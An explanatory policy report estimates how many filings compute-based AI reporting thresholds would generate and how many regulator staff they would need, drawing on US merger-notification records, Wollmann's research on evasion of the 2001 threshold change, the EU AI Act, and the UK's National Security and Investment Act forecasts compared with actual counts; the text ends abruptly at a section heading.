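# How many filings AI reporting thresholds would produce, and how many staff a regulator would need

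## What has to be estimated

A threshold-based reporting rule requires a company to send a public authority a report, called a notification or filing, once some measurable quantity passes a set level. Competition authorities have used such rules for decades. Since 2023, governments have begun to apply them to AI developers, usually with the amount of computation used to train a model as the trigger. Anyone who writes such a rule has to estimate how many filings it will produce and how many staff the authority will need to handle them. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, warn that a government that underestimates these numbers may fail to build the capacity to apply its own law.

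Merger control is the older case. American companies used to complete mergers before the competition agencies had reviewed them, and courts often declined to undo them afterward. Congress passed the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act in 1976 so that the agencies could review deals first. The buyer and seller now file with both the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) if the deal is large enough, which depends mainly on its value. A 2000 amendment set the lowest value that can trigger a filing at $50 million. The law requires the FTC to adjust that figure every year in line with gross national product, and it rose to $133.9 million on February 17, 2026, according to the agency's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026).

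The European Union's AI Act contains the closest counterpart for AI. A developer must notify the European Commission of any general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task, like the models behind chatbots) whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP. FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer carries out during training. It measures the total number of operations, not the speed; *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares it to the distance a car has traveled. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one NVIDIA A100, a chip that many developers have used for training, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 of those chips a week. Heim and Koessler put the rental cost of such a run, on newer chips, at roughly $7 million, excluding salaries and earlier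 experiments.

### Thresholds on compute and thresholds on capability

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. A capability threshold is a level of measured ability above which a rule applies, such as the ability to give real help to someone building a biological weapon. The AI Act uses both. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning the most advanced capabilities, which are assessed with benchmarks and other technical tests. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them.

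Compute thresholds can also move with the industry. Kumar and Manning distinguish a fixed threshold, such as 10^25 FLOP, from a frontier-connected threshold, which covers every model within a certain number of orders of magnitude of the largest training run so far. If that distance were one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) and the largest run had used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. The choice strongly affects the number of filings. The compute behind leading models has grown four- or fivefold a year over the past decade, and with that growth a fixed threshold covers more models each year.

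The law is concerned with capability, but reporting thresholds start with compute, mostly because it is available early. A developer can work out the compute of a planned run from the model's design and the amount of training data, whereas a capability test needs a model to test. The AI Act's preamble, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, similarly says that training takes considerable planning and developers allocate the compute in advance, so they know before a run ends that it will cross the threshold. The figure is also cheap to produce, and a cloud company that rents out the chips can check it without seeing the model. Heim and Koessler, who set out most of these advantages, still call compute a very crude proxy for risk and want it used only as an initial filter, with capability tests deciding what a developer must then do. *Beyond Training (2026)* likewise accepts compute as a pre-screen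 at the training stage, but not as a way to govern a model afterwards.

The definition of training compute changes the count. The AI Act includes all the compute used to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning (further training on narrower data). Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run. They argue that if every fine-tuned version had to be measured again, the burden on each developer would grow and the rule would cover more companies.

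### Telling the authority and waiting for it

Rules of this kind differ in what a company may do while the authority reviews its filing. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, the parties to most deals must wait 30 days after filing before they close. If staff at the responsible agency want more information, they issue a "Second Request" for business documents and data. The companies must then wait until they have substantially complied and a second period, typically another 30 days, has passed. If the staff do nothing, the deal can go ahead when the waiting period ends.

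The AI Act only requires the developer to notify the European Commission. The Commission's *Article 52* page gives a deadline of two weeks after the model meets the condition, or after it becomes known that it will. The article contains no waiting period, so training and sales can continue. Some proposals go further than merger law. In the United States, the proposed Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 would have required developers of the highest-compute models to submit a safety plan and obtain a permit before training or deployment.

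These differences determine who bears the consequences when an authority has too few staff. Where a deal can proceed unless the authority objects in time, as in merger control, deals close when nobody reads the filings before the deadline. Under a permit rule, the company bears the delay. Under a duty to inform, unread filings pile up with no visible effect, and outsiders may not find out until something goes wrong with one of the reported models.

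### The workload formula

Court administrators solved a similar staffing problem some time ago. The method, weighted caseload, appears in the California Courts' *Research and data* and in a document of the North Carolina General Assembly. They take the number of new cases of each type in a year, multiply it by the average time that such a case needs (a serious felony needs more than a misdemeanor), and compare the total with the hours that one judge or clerk has available. AI notification needs one more term, for models that remain under supervision after the authority has dealt with the filing:

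> hours per year = new filings × (intake hours + escalation rate × in-depth hours) + models under supervision × yearly hours per model
>
> staff = hours per year ÷ 1,500

Intake hours are the time staff spend logging each filing, checking that it is complete and reading it once. Staff then triage the filings, so that most get only this short look and a few get an in-depth review. The escalation rate is the share of filings that get an in-depth review, and in-depth hours are the time one such review takes. The result is in full-time equivalents (FTE), each equal to one person's working year. A year of 40-hour weeks is 2,080 paid hours, of which an assumed 1,500 remain after leave, training and general office work.

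As an example with invented numbers, suppose an authority receives 20 new filings in a year. Intake takes 50 hours per filing, and a quarter of the filings escalate to an in-depth review that takes 1,000 hours. The average filing then takes 50 + 0.25 × 1,000 = 300 hours, and all 20 take 6,000. The authority also supervises 40 models from earlier years at 300 hours each, which adds another 12,000 hours. The total is 18,000 hours, or 12 staff.

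Some inputs affect staffing more than others. If intake took 100 hours instead of 50, the authority would need almost 13 people. If half the filings escalated instead of a quarter, it would need more than 15. At an escalation rate of 2%, in-depth review would add only 20 hours to the average filing, so intake would take more time. An authority should therefore focus on getting its in-depth reviews right if it expects to escalate often, and on its intake forms if it expects to escalate rarely.

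The formula also spreads work evenly over the year, but filings don't arrive evenly, which matters most where the law sets a 30-day deadline. It leaves out the hours staff spend on court cases, on writing guidance, and on looking for companies that should have filed and did not.

### Escalation, false positives and false negatives

American merger filings illustrate these terms. The FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report* for fiscal year 2025 counts 2,006 reported transactions. The agencies could legally issue a Second Request in 1,944 of them and issued 41, an escalation rate of 2.1%.

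A false positive is a required filing for a case that turns out to need no action. The two agencies took enforcement action against 18 transactions that year, two of which had not come through a Hart-Scott-Rodino filing. The other 16 were less than 1% of the year's reported deals, though this is a rough calculation because an action may concern a filing from the year before. By the strict definition, about 99 in 100 filings were false positives. That rate is less bad than it sounds, because nobody could have picked out the 16 beforehand and most of the other filings needed little more than an intake reading from the agencies. The parties still had to prepare the forms and pay a fee, which now starts at $35,000.

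A false negative is a case that needed action but that the rule did not catch. The two unreported deals are examples, and the true number may be higher because an agency can count only the misses it later finds. In AI, the obvious candidates for false negatives are small, specialized models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes how MegaSyn, a program for designing drug molecules, produced tens of thousands of highly toxic candidate molecules in under six hours when researchers set it to look for poisons. The article also notes that models in some specialized fields need so little training compute that a threshold may not restrict them in practice.

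The AI Act has a partial remedy for errors in both directions. A developer whose model is above the threshold may argue, with its notification, that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission may designate a model that nobody notified, if it becomes aware of it. Both remedies take staff time. An official has to read and answer every rebuttal, so a filing that the developer considers a false positive can be among the more time-consuming ones.

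### Flow and stock

Flow is the number of new filings in a year. Stock is the number of models already notified that still need supervision. A merger authority deals almost entirely with flow, because its work on a deal ends once the deal closes or is abandoned, apart from the few settlements whose conditions need monitoring. An AI regulator remains responsible for a model while it is on the market. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has had the power to demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission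 must also publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date.

In the invented example, suppose that filings stay at exactly 20 a year and that no developer withdraws a model.

| Year | New filings | Models under supervision | Hours on filings | Hours on supervision | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 6,000 | 12,000 | 12 |
| 2 | 20 | 60 | 6,000 | 18,000 | 16 |
| 3 | 20 | 80 | 6,000 | 24,000 | 20 |

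The authority needs four more people every year even though the number of filings per year stays the same. Growth stops only when developers retire models as fast as they release them. If a model stays in use for four years on average, the stock settles at 20 × 4 = 80 models and the staff at 20 people. How long models stay in use therefore matters as much as the number of filings, but forecasts seldom include it. Kumar and Manning, for example, forecast how many models developers will have released above a given threshold by a given date. Some of those models will be out of use by then, so the total is an upper bound on the stock the forecast implies, and its yearly increase estimates the flow.

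### Why merger and investment records serve as evidence

AI notification is too new to have a useful record of its own. Merger control has one, and so does investment screening, in which a government examines purchases of sensitive companies for national security risks. The 2025 Hart-Scott-Rodino report, the forty-eighth in its series, gives ten years of filings and Second Requests side by side. Records like these provide official counts for two of the formula's inputs: how many filings a threshold produced and how many of them escalated.

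The main doubt is whether mergers are a good comparison for AI models. Mergers number in the thousands, and an authority normally reviews each one once. AI models above the thresholds number in the tens. In mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, had identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it could not confidently rule out. In a pool of 1,944 mergers, one extra Second Request changes the escalation rate by about a twentieth of a percentage point. Among 20 models, one extra review changes it by five points, so the average rate for mergers is a poor guide to what a small AI office will face in a particular year.

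The second reason for doubt is more serious. An authority supervises a model for as long as people use it, and merger records contain almost nothing about that kind of work. They can help estimate the part of the formula inside the brackets, but evidence for the yearly hours per model has to come from elsewhere. Those hours account for two-thirds of the work in the first year of the invented example and four-fifths by the third.

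## United States merger notification: what happens when a threshold moves

A deal worth less than the Hart-Scott-Rodino threshold, now $133.9 million, needs no filing. Companies generally must file for deals above a second threshold, which Congress set at $200 million in 2000 and which also rises each year. Between the two thresholds, whether they must file depends on the sales and assets of the buyer and the seller. Both of them send a form, so one deal usually produces two filings. In fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 through September 2025), the FTC and the Department of Justice (DOJ) received 3,851 filings about 2,006 transactions. The agencies calculate their published rates per transaction, so the equivalent rates per filing are about half as high.

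Staff at both agencies read the forms. If either agency wants to look further, the two agree on which one will, a step they call clearance. The investigators then have the rest of the 30-day waiting period (15 days for a cash tender offer or a bankruptcy sale) to decide whether to issue a Second Request. They can end the wait early if the parties have asked. The agencies cannot forbid a merger themselves at that point, so if they still object, they have to persuade the parties to change or drop the deal, or ask a federal court for an injunction.

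The counts for fiscal year 2025 narrow quickly:

| Stage | Transactions | Share of adjusted total |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 2,006 | |
| Open to a Second Request (adjusted total) | 1,944 | 100% |
| Initial investigation by one agency | 189 | 9.7% |
| Second Request | 41 | 2.1% |
| Enforcement action | 18, of which 16 reported | 0.8% (reported deals only) |

The adjustment excludes 62 transactions, mostly incomplete filings, withdrawn filings and deals that turned out not to require a filing. About four in five initial investigations ended without a Second Request. Of the 18 enforcement actions, five were lawsuits and five were negotiated settlements. In the other eight, the parties abandoned four deals and restructured four.

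Larger deals get more attention, but only the very largest get much more. The FTC and DOJ report that they investigated 10 of the 19 deals worth more than $10 billion and issued Second Requests in four. Deals worth less than $300 million made up 28% of the adjusted total and also drew four Second Requests, all for deals worth between $150 million and $200 million. The share of all deals that got an initial investigation was almost the same a year earlier, at 9.3%, according to the FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report Fiscal Year 2024*.

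Some companies do not file when they should. The agencies look for missed filings in the news and hear about them from competitors and customers. In fiscal year 2025 they received 31 late filings for deals that had already closed. The penalty can reach $53,088 a day, although the agencies generally do not seek one for a first, inadvertent failure that the company promptly corrects.

### Ten years of swings

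The number of filings can double or halve while the rule stays almost the same. Over these ten years, the threshold changed only through its yearly adjustment.

| Fiscal year | Transactions reported | Second Requests | Second Requests as share of adjusted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,832 | 54 | 3.0% |
| 2017 | 2,052 | 51 | 2.6% |
| 2018 | 2,111 | 45 | 2.2% |
| 2019 | 2,089 | 61 | 3.0% |
| 2020 | 1,637 | 48 | 3.0% |
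| 2021 | 3,520 | 66 | 1.9% |
| 2022 | 3,152 | 47 | 1.6% |
| 2023 | 1,805 | 37 | 2.1% |
| 2024 | 2,031 | 59 | 3.0% |
| 2025 | 2,006 | 41 | 2.1% |

A planner who assumed that each year would match the one before would have had a median error of 11% over 2017–2025, but would have expected fewer than half of the transactions that arrived in 2021 and 75% more than arrived in 2023. Months vary even more than years. Companies reported 57 transactions in May 2020 and 575 in November 2021, and the 30-day clock ran on each of them.

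A single-number forecast of filings is therefore of limited use for staffing, even for an authority with decades of data. Based on this record, a sensible forecast for merger filings would be about 2,000, with a range of 1,600 to 3,500. An AI authority has no such record, and its filings will probably increase over time, so its range should be wider still. It also needs a plan for handling the top of the range, such as borrowing staff or shortening the first reading.

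The number of in-depth reviews has varied less than the number of filings. When reported transactions more than doubled between 2020 and 2021, Second Requests rose by only 38%, and the next year they fell back to 47 although filings stayed above 3,000. Perhaps the additional deals were mostly harmless, or perhaps the agencies had only enough investigators for about 50 in-depth reviews a year and chose the worst cases. The counts alone fit both explanations, and the difference matters when using these rates to predict how many filings a new authority would need to review.

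The agencies' own practices can also change how long parties wait after filing. In fiscal year 2020 the agencies ended the waiting period early for 861 of the 1,133 transactions whose parties asked. In 2023 they granted none of 780 requests. High filing volume may explain why this change began, but it can't explain all of it, because filings had fallen back by 2023.

### The 2001 change

The $15 million threshold had stood since 1976 when Congress raised it to $50 million, effective February 1, 2001. Companies reported 245 transactions in January 2001 and 66 in February. The annual totals, which come from the FTC and DOJ's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2000* (2001), from FTC and DOJ (2002) and from the FTC and DOJ's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2002*, look almost as dramatic:

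| Fiscal year | Threshold | Transactions reported | Second Requests | Second Requests as share of adjusted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | $15 million | 4,926 | 98 | 2.1% |
| 2001 | $15 million, then $50 million from February | 2,376 | 70 | 3.1% |
| 2002 | $50 million | 1,187 | 49 | 4.3% |

Economists summarize this kind of response as an elasticity, roughly the percentage change in filings for each 1% change in the threshold. For large changes it is best to calculate it with natural logarithms:

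> elasticity = ln(filings after ÷ filings before) ÷ ln(threshold after ÷ threshold before)

Using the totals for 2000 and 2002, that gives ln(1,187 ÷ 4,926) ÷ ln(50 ÷ 15) = −1.42 ÷ 1.20, or about −1.2.

That figure is much too high, because the merger boom ended at the same time. The total value of reported deals fell from about $3 trillion in fiscal year 2000 to $565 billion in 2002, and the agencies attributed the drop in filings to both the rule change and the decline in mergers. Filings had started to fall before the rule changed. From October 2000 through January 2001, companies reported 13% fewer transactions than in the same months a year earlier, though some with deals under $50 million may have been waiting for the rule to change in February.

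The report for fiscal year 2000 sorts deals by size, so the effect of the higher threshold can be separated from that of the slump. Of 4,749 adjusted transactions, 2,247 were worth less than $50 million. The new threshold would have removed these deals, 47% of the total, and left 2,502. The elasticity is ln(2,502 ÷ 4,749) ÷ ln(50 ÷ 15) = −0.64 ÷ 1.20, or about −0.53, so a threshold 10% higher would have cut filings by about 5%. The rule on its own would have reduced the 2000 total of 4,926 to about 2,600. The actual figure for 2002 was less than half of that, so the slump cut filings by a slightly larger percentage than the rule did.

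This estimate is slightly flawed because it includes 168 deals, out of 2,247, that were worth less than $15 million. Companies had to report them only because of a separate test, based on the percentage of shares acquired, that Congress abolished at the same time. Without those deals, the elasticity is −0.50.

The more important limit is that the elasticity changes with the size of the threshold. In the same 2000 data, it is −0.46 when the threshold moves from $15 million to $25 million, −0.72 from $100 million to $200 million, and −0.87 from $500 million to $1 billion. No single elasticity can therefore be applied to AI, but the same method would work for a compute threshold. Given a list of AI models by training compute, a regulator could count how many fall between the old threshold and the new one.

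Raising the threshold reduced investigative work proportionally less than it reduced filings. Deals under $50 million made up 47% of transactions in 2000, but only 26% of initial investigations and 22% of Second Requests. In the workload formula, raising a threshold saves mostly intake hours and increases the escalation rate among the remaining filings. This is one reason Second Requests rose from 2.1% to 4.3% of transactions while their number halved.

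### What happened to the deals below the new line

The calculation above treats the set of deals as fixed, but companies knew about the new rule and could act on it. Congress exempted small mergers on the assumption that they rarely harm competition. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) uses the 2001 change to examine what companies and investigators did once the exemption covered more deals.

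Wollmann uses data on more than 57,000 mergers from 1994 to 2011 and combines three comparisons. The first is between mergers before and after the change. The second is between deals large enough to need a filing throughout and "newly exempt" deals, which needed one only before 2001. The large deals serve as a control because a recession or a stock market boom should affect both groups. The third is between horizontal mergers, where the buyer and target have the same four-digit industry code and may therefore compete, and all other mergers. Only horizontal mergers faced much risk from antitrust review. If companies were responding to the loss of scrutiny, horizontal mergers should have risen relative to other mergers among the newly exempt deals but not among the large ones.

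Wollmann found that investigations of newly exempt deals fell almost to zero. Horizontal mergers in that group rose sharply, to about 324 a year more than the comparison groups would predict. He interprets the rise as lost deterrence, meaning that some companies had previously not proposed mergers with competitors because they expected the agencies to see them.

Wollmann (2018), in *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"*, finds that his estimates barely change when he drops deals above $150 million, to make the control deals closer in size to the exempt ones, or when he drops software, which accounts for about a tenth of the exempt horizontal mergers. He couldn't use the most obvious test, a comparison of deals just above and just below $50 million, because people prefer round numbers. There are 293 deals at exactly $50 million, and no more than ten in any nearby $100,000 band. The FTC's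 count of investigations into unreported deals was not available, so he doubled the DOJ's count as an estimate.

The best-known objections come from Alec Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*. Stapp accepts the design and the finding that merger activity rose, but disputes what can be concluded from it about harm. One problem is that an industry code can be much broader than a market. He cites work on 80 cartel indictments from the 1970s, in 52 of which the four-digit industry was at least 100 times as large as the affected market. Two companies that share a code may sell different products in different states. This is a good reason not to treat all 324 additional mergers a year as anticompetitive, but a weaker reason to doubt that companies responded to the threshold change, since crude codes would tend to blur any difference between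 horizontal and other mergers, and Wollmann found a clear one.

Stapp also points out that the data do not distinguish harmful mergers from useful ones. Companies might have avoided small horizontal deals before 2001 because review was slow and costly, or because they feared that the agencies would wrongly object. Wollmann concedes this in the paper and says that his findings do not by themselves favor one threshold over another. The study also cannot show whether the change led the agencies to block fewer mergers, because they blocked so few in either period, an average of 13 a year before the change and 9 a year after it.

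Later work on kidney dialysis fills part of that gap. Clinics compete locally, so even a small merger can leave a town with one provider. Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger* reports that exempt dialysis mergers almost completely escaped enforcement and that quality of care got worse. Mandatory reporting of every dialysis merger between 1996 and 2017 would have produced about $2 billion in benefits at a cost of $10 million. Dialysis is probably close to the worst case, so that ratio shouldn't be applied to small mergers in general.

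The 2019 study may also have missed a lot, because it needed the price of each deal and companies do not publish the price in about 60% of mergers. Wollmann examined those deals in a 2023 paper, *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*. Horizontal mergers among them also rose relative to other mergers after 2001, and the rise was 5 to 10 percentage points larger than among deals with published prices. By 2011 the number of deals with unpublished prices had grown nearly 50% relative to the rest. Wollmann argues that some companies withhold the price to avoid alerting the agencies. If so, raising the threshold left the authorities with less information from both filings and company announcements.

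*The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* compares industries by how exposed they were to the 2001 change, and likewise finds a shift toward mergers within the same industry and toward repeat buyers. It also finds a shift toward larger deals, which is harder to explain by an exemption for small ones, and the pattern differs sharply between goods and services.

The main lesson for an AI rule is that a threshold can increase the number of cases below it. If a regulator exempts models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, their number may rise above today's count. Avoiding the threshold may well be easier for AI developers than for merging companies. Two parties with opposing interests negotiate a merger's price, and the law forbids them to adjust it to avoid filing. A developer chooses how much compute to use and can stop a training run just short of the threshold.

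In February 2020, the FTC ordered the five largest American technology companies to disclose their unreported acquisitions of the previous decade, to check what it had been missing in that industry. An AI authority could order similar disclosures every few years from a sample of developers below its threshold. Otherwise it will know little about the cases its threshold misses.

### Indexing the threshold

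From 1976 to 2001 the threshold stayed at $15 million while the economy and company prices grew. Partly as a result, reported transactions rose from 1,529 in fiscal year 1991 to 4,926 in 2000. The 2000 amendment required yearly adjustments for changes in gross national product. The FTC has made these since fiscal year 2005, usually announcing the new threshold in January, 30 days before it takes effect. The threshold rose from $119.5 million to $126.4 million in 2025 and to $133.9 million in 2026, or almost 6% each time. With an elasticity of −0.53, a 6% rise would remove about 3% of filings if deals stayed the same size, but deal values tend to grow as well, so indexing mainly keeps the number of filings from climbing.

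Not everyone agrees with that goal. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2021) notes that the vast majority of deals now escape antitrust review, and links this to the rising threshold. A dialysis monopoly in one town harms patients just as much whether or not the national economy has grown.

An AI threshold could also be indexed, but gross national product would be a nearly useless index. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP that rose 6% a year would reach 1.3 × 10^25 after five years. If the compute used to train leading models kept quadrupling every year, it would grow about 1,000-fold over the same period. Indexing the threshold to that growth would raise it to about 10^28 FLOP, which would in effect make it a frontier-connected threshold.

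Such an index would keep the number of filings, and the staff needed for intake, roughly stable. But models would drop out of the rule without becoming any safer. A 10^26 FLOP model would require a notification in the first year but not two years later, when the threshold would be 1.6 × 10^26. That makes sense if the danger comes mainly from the newest and least understood models. If the worry is a fixed ability, such as help with a biological weapon, the threshold should instead fall over time, because better training methods let developers reach a given ability with less compute each year.

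The FTC adjusts its thresholds using gross national product, which the government publishes, so any company can check the arithmetic. A threshold tied to the size of the largest training run would also be harder to administer, because that size is often a trade secret. The authority would have to collect the figure first, and developers would need to know the resulting threshold before they planned a run.

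### Hours per filing

The total work of filing depends on the form as well as on how many filings the threshold produces. On February 10, 2025, the FTC replaced its decades-old merger form with a much longer one. The new form asked for more about the deal, the companies' ownership and the markets where they compete, so that staff could screen deals within the first 30 days. In the November 2024 rule that introduced the form, the FTC estimated that an average filing would take 105 hours to prepare, up from 37. The estimated increase ranged from about 10 hours for the simplest filings to 121 for a buyer whose business overlaps with the target's.

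These are hours for the companies and their lawyers. They are a poor guide to how long the agencies take to read a filing, which the annual reports do not give. At 3,851 filings a year, the additional 68 hours per filing total about 262,000 hours, or 175 people working full time. An AI authority that designs a detailed form should count these hours separately from its own staff time. It should also expect some trade-off between the two, since a form that asks too little leaves staff to find out the rest themselves.

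Companies seem to have filed early to avoid the new, longer form. They reported 213 transactions in February 2025, compared with 139 a year earlier, and 75 in March, compared with 123. The total for the year hardly changed, so the form apparently affected the timing of filings more than their number, although one year is weak evidence.

On February 12, 2026, a federal district court in Texas struck down the new form, and an appeals court refused to suspend that decision while the FTC appealed. The old 37-hour form became the legal requirement again, though companies could still use the new one. Both agencies consider the old form inadequate for reviewing modern mergers. In March they asked the public what to change, and the FTC said it was considering a new rule whatever the outcome of the appeal, which was still pending in June.

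The new form no longer required companies to break down their revenue by industry code, so the 2025 annual report lacks the tables of deals by industry found in earlier editions. Wollmann used those tables, along with the tables by deal size, to work out the effects of the 2001 change. An AI authority that wants to check later whether it set its threshold in the right place should decide before the first filing arrives which figures it will publish, starting with the number of models in each band of compute.

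## United Kingdom investment screening: an official forecast checked against the count

Britain's investment screening law relies mostly on descriptions of what a company does, whereas the American merger thresholds are sums of money. The British law is therefore a closer model for an AI rule that uses a capability threshold. Before Parliament passed the law, the government published an estimate of how many filings it would produce, which can now be checked against four full years of counts.

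The National Security and Investment Act 2021 took full effect on January 4, 2022. It lets the government examine purchases of companies and assets that might threaten national security. A buyer must file if the target carries out certain activities in one of 17 sensitive areas, such as defense, quantum technology or artificial intelligence, and the purchase takes the buyer's holding past 25%, 50% or 75%. The buyer must then get approval before completing the deal. A deal completed without it is legally void. Filing is voluntary in the rest of the economy. The government can also "call in" any deal for an in-depth review, even if nobody filed. The law applies to British buyers as well as foreign ones, and filing is free.

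The UK Government's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2024), the annual report for 2023–24, describes how the government reviews filings. The Investment Security Unit, a team in the Cabinet Office, checks each filing and accepts or rejects it. Acceptance starts a review period of 30 working days, in which the government either clears the deal or calls it in. After a call-in, the government has another 30 working days, which it can extend by 45, and it can agree on a further extension with the buyer. It then either clears the deal or issues a final order, which can impose conditions, block the deal or require the parties to undo it.

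### How the government built its forecast

The first forecast, made in 2018 when the government planned for voluntary filing only, was for 200 filings a year, 100 call-ins and 50 remedies (conditions or prohibitions). By November 2020 the government had decided to make filing compulsory in the sensitive areas and had added to the list of areas. The impact assessment by the business department (BEIS), *National Security and Investment Bill* (2020), raised the forecast to between 1,000 and 1,830 filings a year, five to nine times the earlier figure, mainly because of these policy changes. It lowered the forecasts for call-ins to between 70 and 95 and for remedies to about 10.

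The department estimated three groups of deals separately:

| Type of deal | Main data source | Forecast filings a year |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase of shares in a UK company | Commercial databases of mergers | 600–730 |
| Purchase of a foreign parent with a UK subsidiary | Database of company ownership | 120–240 |
| Purchase of assets, such as machinery | Official statistics on asset disposals | 290–860 |

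For the first group, officials counted purchases of at least 15% of a company. They used 57 industry codes to identify deals in the sensitive areas and assumed every such deal would produce a filing. Outside those areas, they assumed only some medium and large companies would contact the government early, and half of those would then file. The 50% figure was a policy assumption with no data behind it.

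The asset estimate was the weakest. Official statistics count companies that dispose of equipment, but not whether they sell or scrap it. The department assumed that 75% of the disposals were not sales. It had no data on sales of intangible assets such as patents.

Officials used a different method to forecast call-ins. They went through British cases from 2019 and 2020 and counted the ones that would have met the new call-in test. They had considered using figures from other countries' screening systems but decided that those countries' laws differed too much in scope and purpose.

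The forecast had included compulsory filings at a 15% shareholding, but Parliament dropped that requirement from the final Act. In a written answer republished on the site Parallel Parliament, the government assessed the effect on the number of filings as "de minimis", or too small to matter.

### The forecast and the counts

The count stayed below the forecast range for two full years and has been inside it for the last two.

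| Year (April to March) | Filings | Call-ins, including deals nobody filed | Share of reviewed filings called in | Final orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official forecast | 1,000–1,830 | 70–95 | | About 10 |
| 2022–23 | 865 | 65 | 7.2% | 15 |
| 2023–24 | 906 | 41 | 4.4% | 5 |
| 2024–25 | 1,143 | 56 | 4.5% | 17 |
| 2025–26 | 1,324 | 60 | 4.4% | 9 |

The government first reported 866 filings for 2022–23 and later revised the figure to 865. The figures for 2024–25 come from the Cabinet Office's *National Security and Investment Act 2021 Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025). Those for 2025–26 come from law firms' summaries of the next annual report, including Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026).

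The UK Government opened its *Call for Evidence* in late 2023. Although filings in the only full year then on record were 13% below the bottom of the forecast range, the minister wrote in the document that the number had been "as expected". A year later, the UK Government's *Report on the National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2024) scaled the forecast to the law's first 27 months, which gave 2,250 to 4,120 filings and 155 to 215 call-ins. The actual counts were 1,994 and 123.

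The law firm TLT, in its *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, attributes the low first-year count to a downturn in deals. This is plausible, since the impact assessment found that the yearly number of acquisitions in the UK ranged from 1,374 to 2,669 between 2005 and 2019. A forecast that assumes every year is alike can't allow for swings of that size.

The later totals make the forecast look more accurate than it was, because it was too low for companies and too high for assets, and the two errors partly canceled out. In 2025–26 the government received 1,324 filings, 6% below the middle of the forecast range. Of these, 1,177 were either mandatory or filed late for deals that should have had a mandatory filing, and all concerned purchases of companies. The department had forecast at most 970 filings for such purchases, including voluntary ones. It had also forecast at least 290 filings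 for assets, which are always voluntary, but there were only 147 voluntary filings of any type.

Part of the error on companies probably arose because the department made its forecast before the legal definitions existed. The government opened its consultation on which activities would require a filing in November 2020, the same month as the forecast, so the department had to use industry codes instead. An AI regulator that forecasts filings before it has settled the definition of a covered model will have the same problem.

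The department forecast about 10 final orders a year, close to the four-year average of 11.5. Call-ins averaged 55 or 56 a year, below the bottom of the forecast range. A review of past cases seems to have predicted rare outcomes better than deal databases predicted the number of filings, although four years of small numbers are too little evidence to be sure.

### From filing to final order

The latest year narrows as follows.

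| Stage, 2025–26 | Number |
|---|---|
| Filings received | 1,324 |
| of which mandatory | 1,135 |
| of which voluntary | 147 |
| of which retrospective (for deals already completed) | 42 |
| Filings reviewed | 1,220 |
| Called in after a filing | 54 (4.4% of those reviewed) |
| Called in without a filing | 6 |
| Final orders | 9 |
| of which prohibitions | 1 |

The figures for reviews and call-ins are from Bristows, and those for final orders are from Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026). The rows do not follow a single set of deals, because some filings from March 2026 were still waiting for a decision and some of the year's final orders concerned deals from the year before. According to Katten, the other eight orders let the deals proceed with conditions.

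The law misses some cases, including the six deals that nobody filed. Officials look for such deals in news reports and commercial data, and other departments refer some to them. Through March 2024 the government called in 123 deals, 14 of which nobody had filed. Nine of those 14 were asset purchases, which never require a filing. The total number of missed deals is unknown, as it is for unreported American mergers.

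The 2020 impact assessment also estimated what each stage would cost the government. Screening one filing for a purchase of shares would cost £2,000 to £3,000, and a standard in-depth review £32,000 to £97,000. A very complex review could cost £509,000. If 4.4% of filings went to in-depth review, standard reviews would add £1,400 to £4,300 to the cost of the average filing, about as much as screening it. A regulator with a similar escalation rate should therefore expect to divide its effort roughly equally between screening and in-depth review, though a few very complex cases could shift the balance toward in-depth review.

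### The queue before the clock starts

The government met its 30-day deadline for every filing in 2024–25, as it had the year before. This is weak evidence of how busy the unit was, because the 30 days start only when the unit accepts a filing, so earlier delays aren't counted.

The average time to accept a mandatory filing rose from six working days in 2023–24 to seven in 2024–25 and, according to Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026), to 11 in 2025–26. A buyer who needs the full review can now expect to wait about 41 working days, or eight weeks. A&O Shearman's *Business as usual* quotes the foreword to the official report, which links the slower acceptance to the rise in filings. Norton Rose Fulbright's *NSI Act annual report 2025-26* makes the same connection.

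At the end of March 2025, 33 filings were waiting for acceptance or rejection. Over the next year the unit received 1,324 filings, accepted 1,242 and rejected 37, according to Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026). These totals imply that the queue grew by 45 to 78 by the end of March 2026, more than doubling while filings rose by about 16%. The same calculation for the previous year gives the 33 that the government reported.

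When staff are already close to their limit, a queue can grow much faster than the work coming in. An AI authority should therefore publish how long it takes to accept filings as well as how often it meets its deadline, because a staff shortage would show up earlier in acceptance times.

### Whether cautious companies explain the rise

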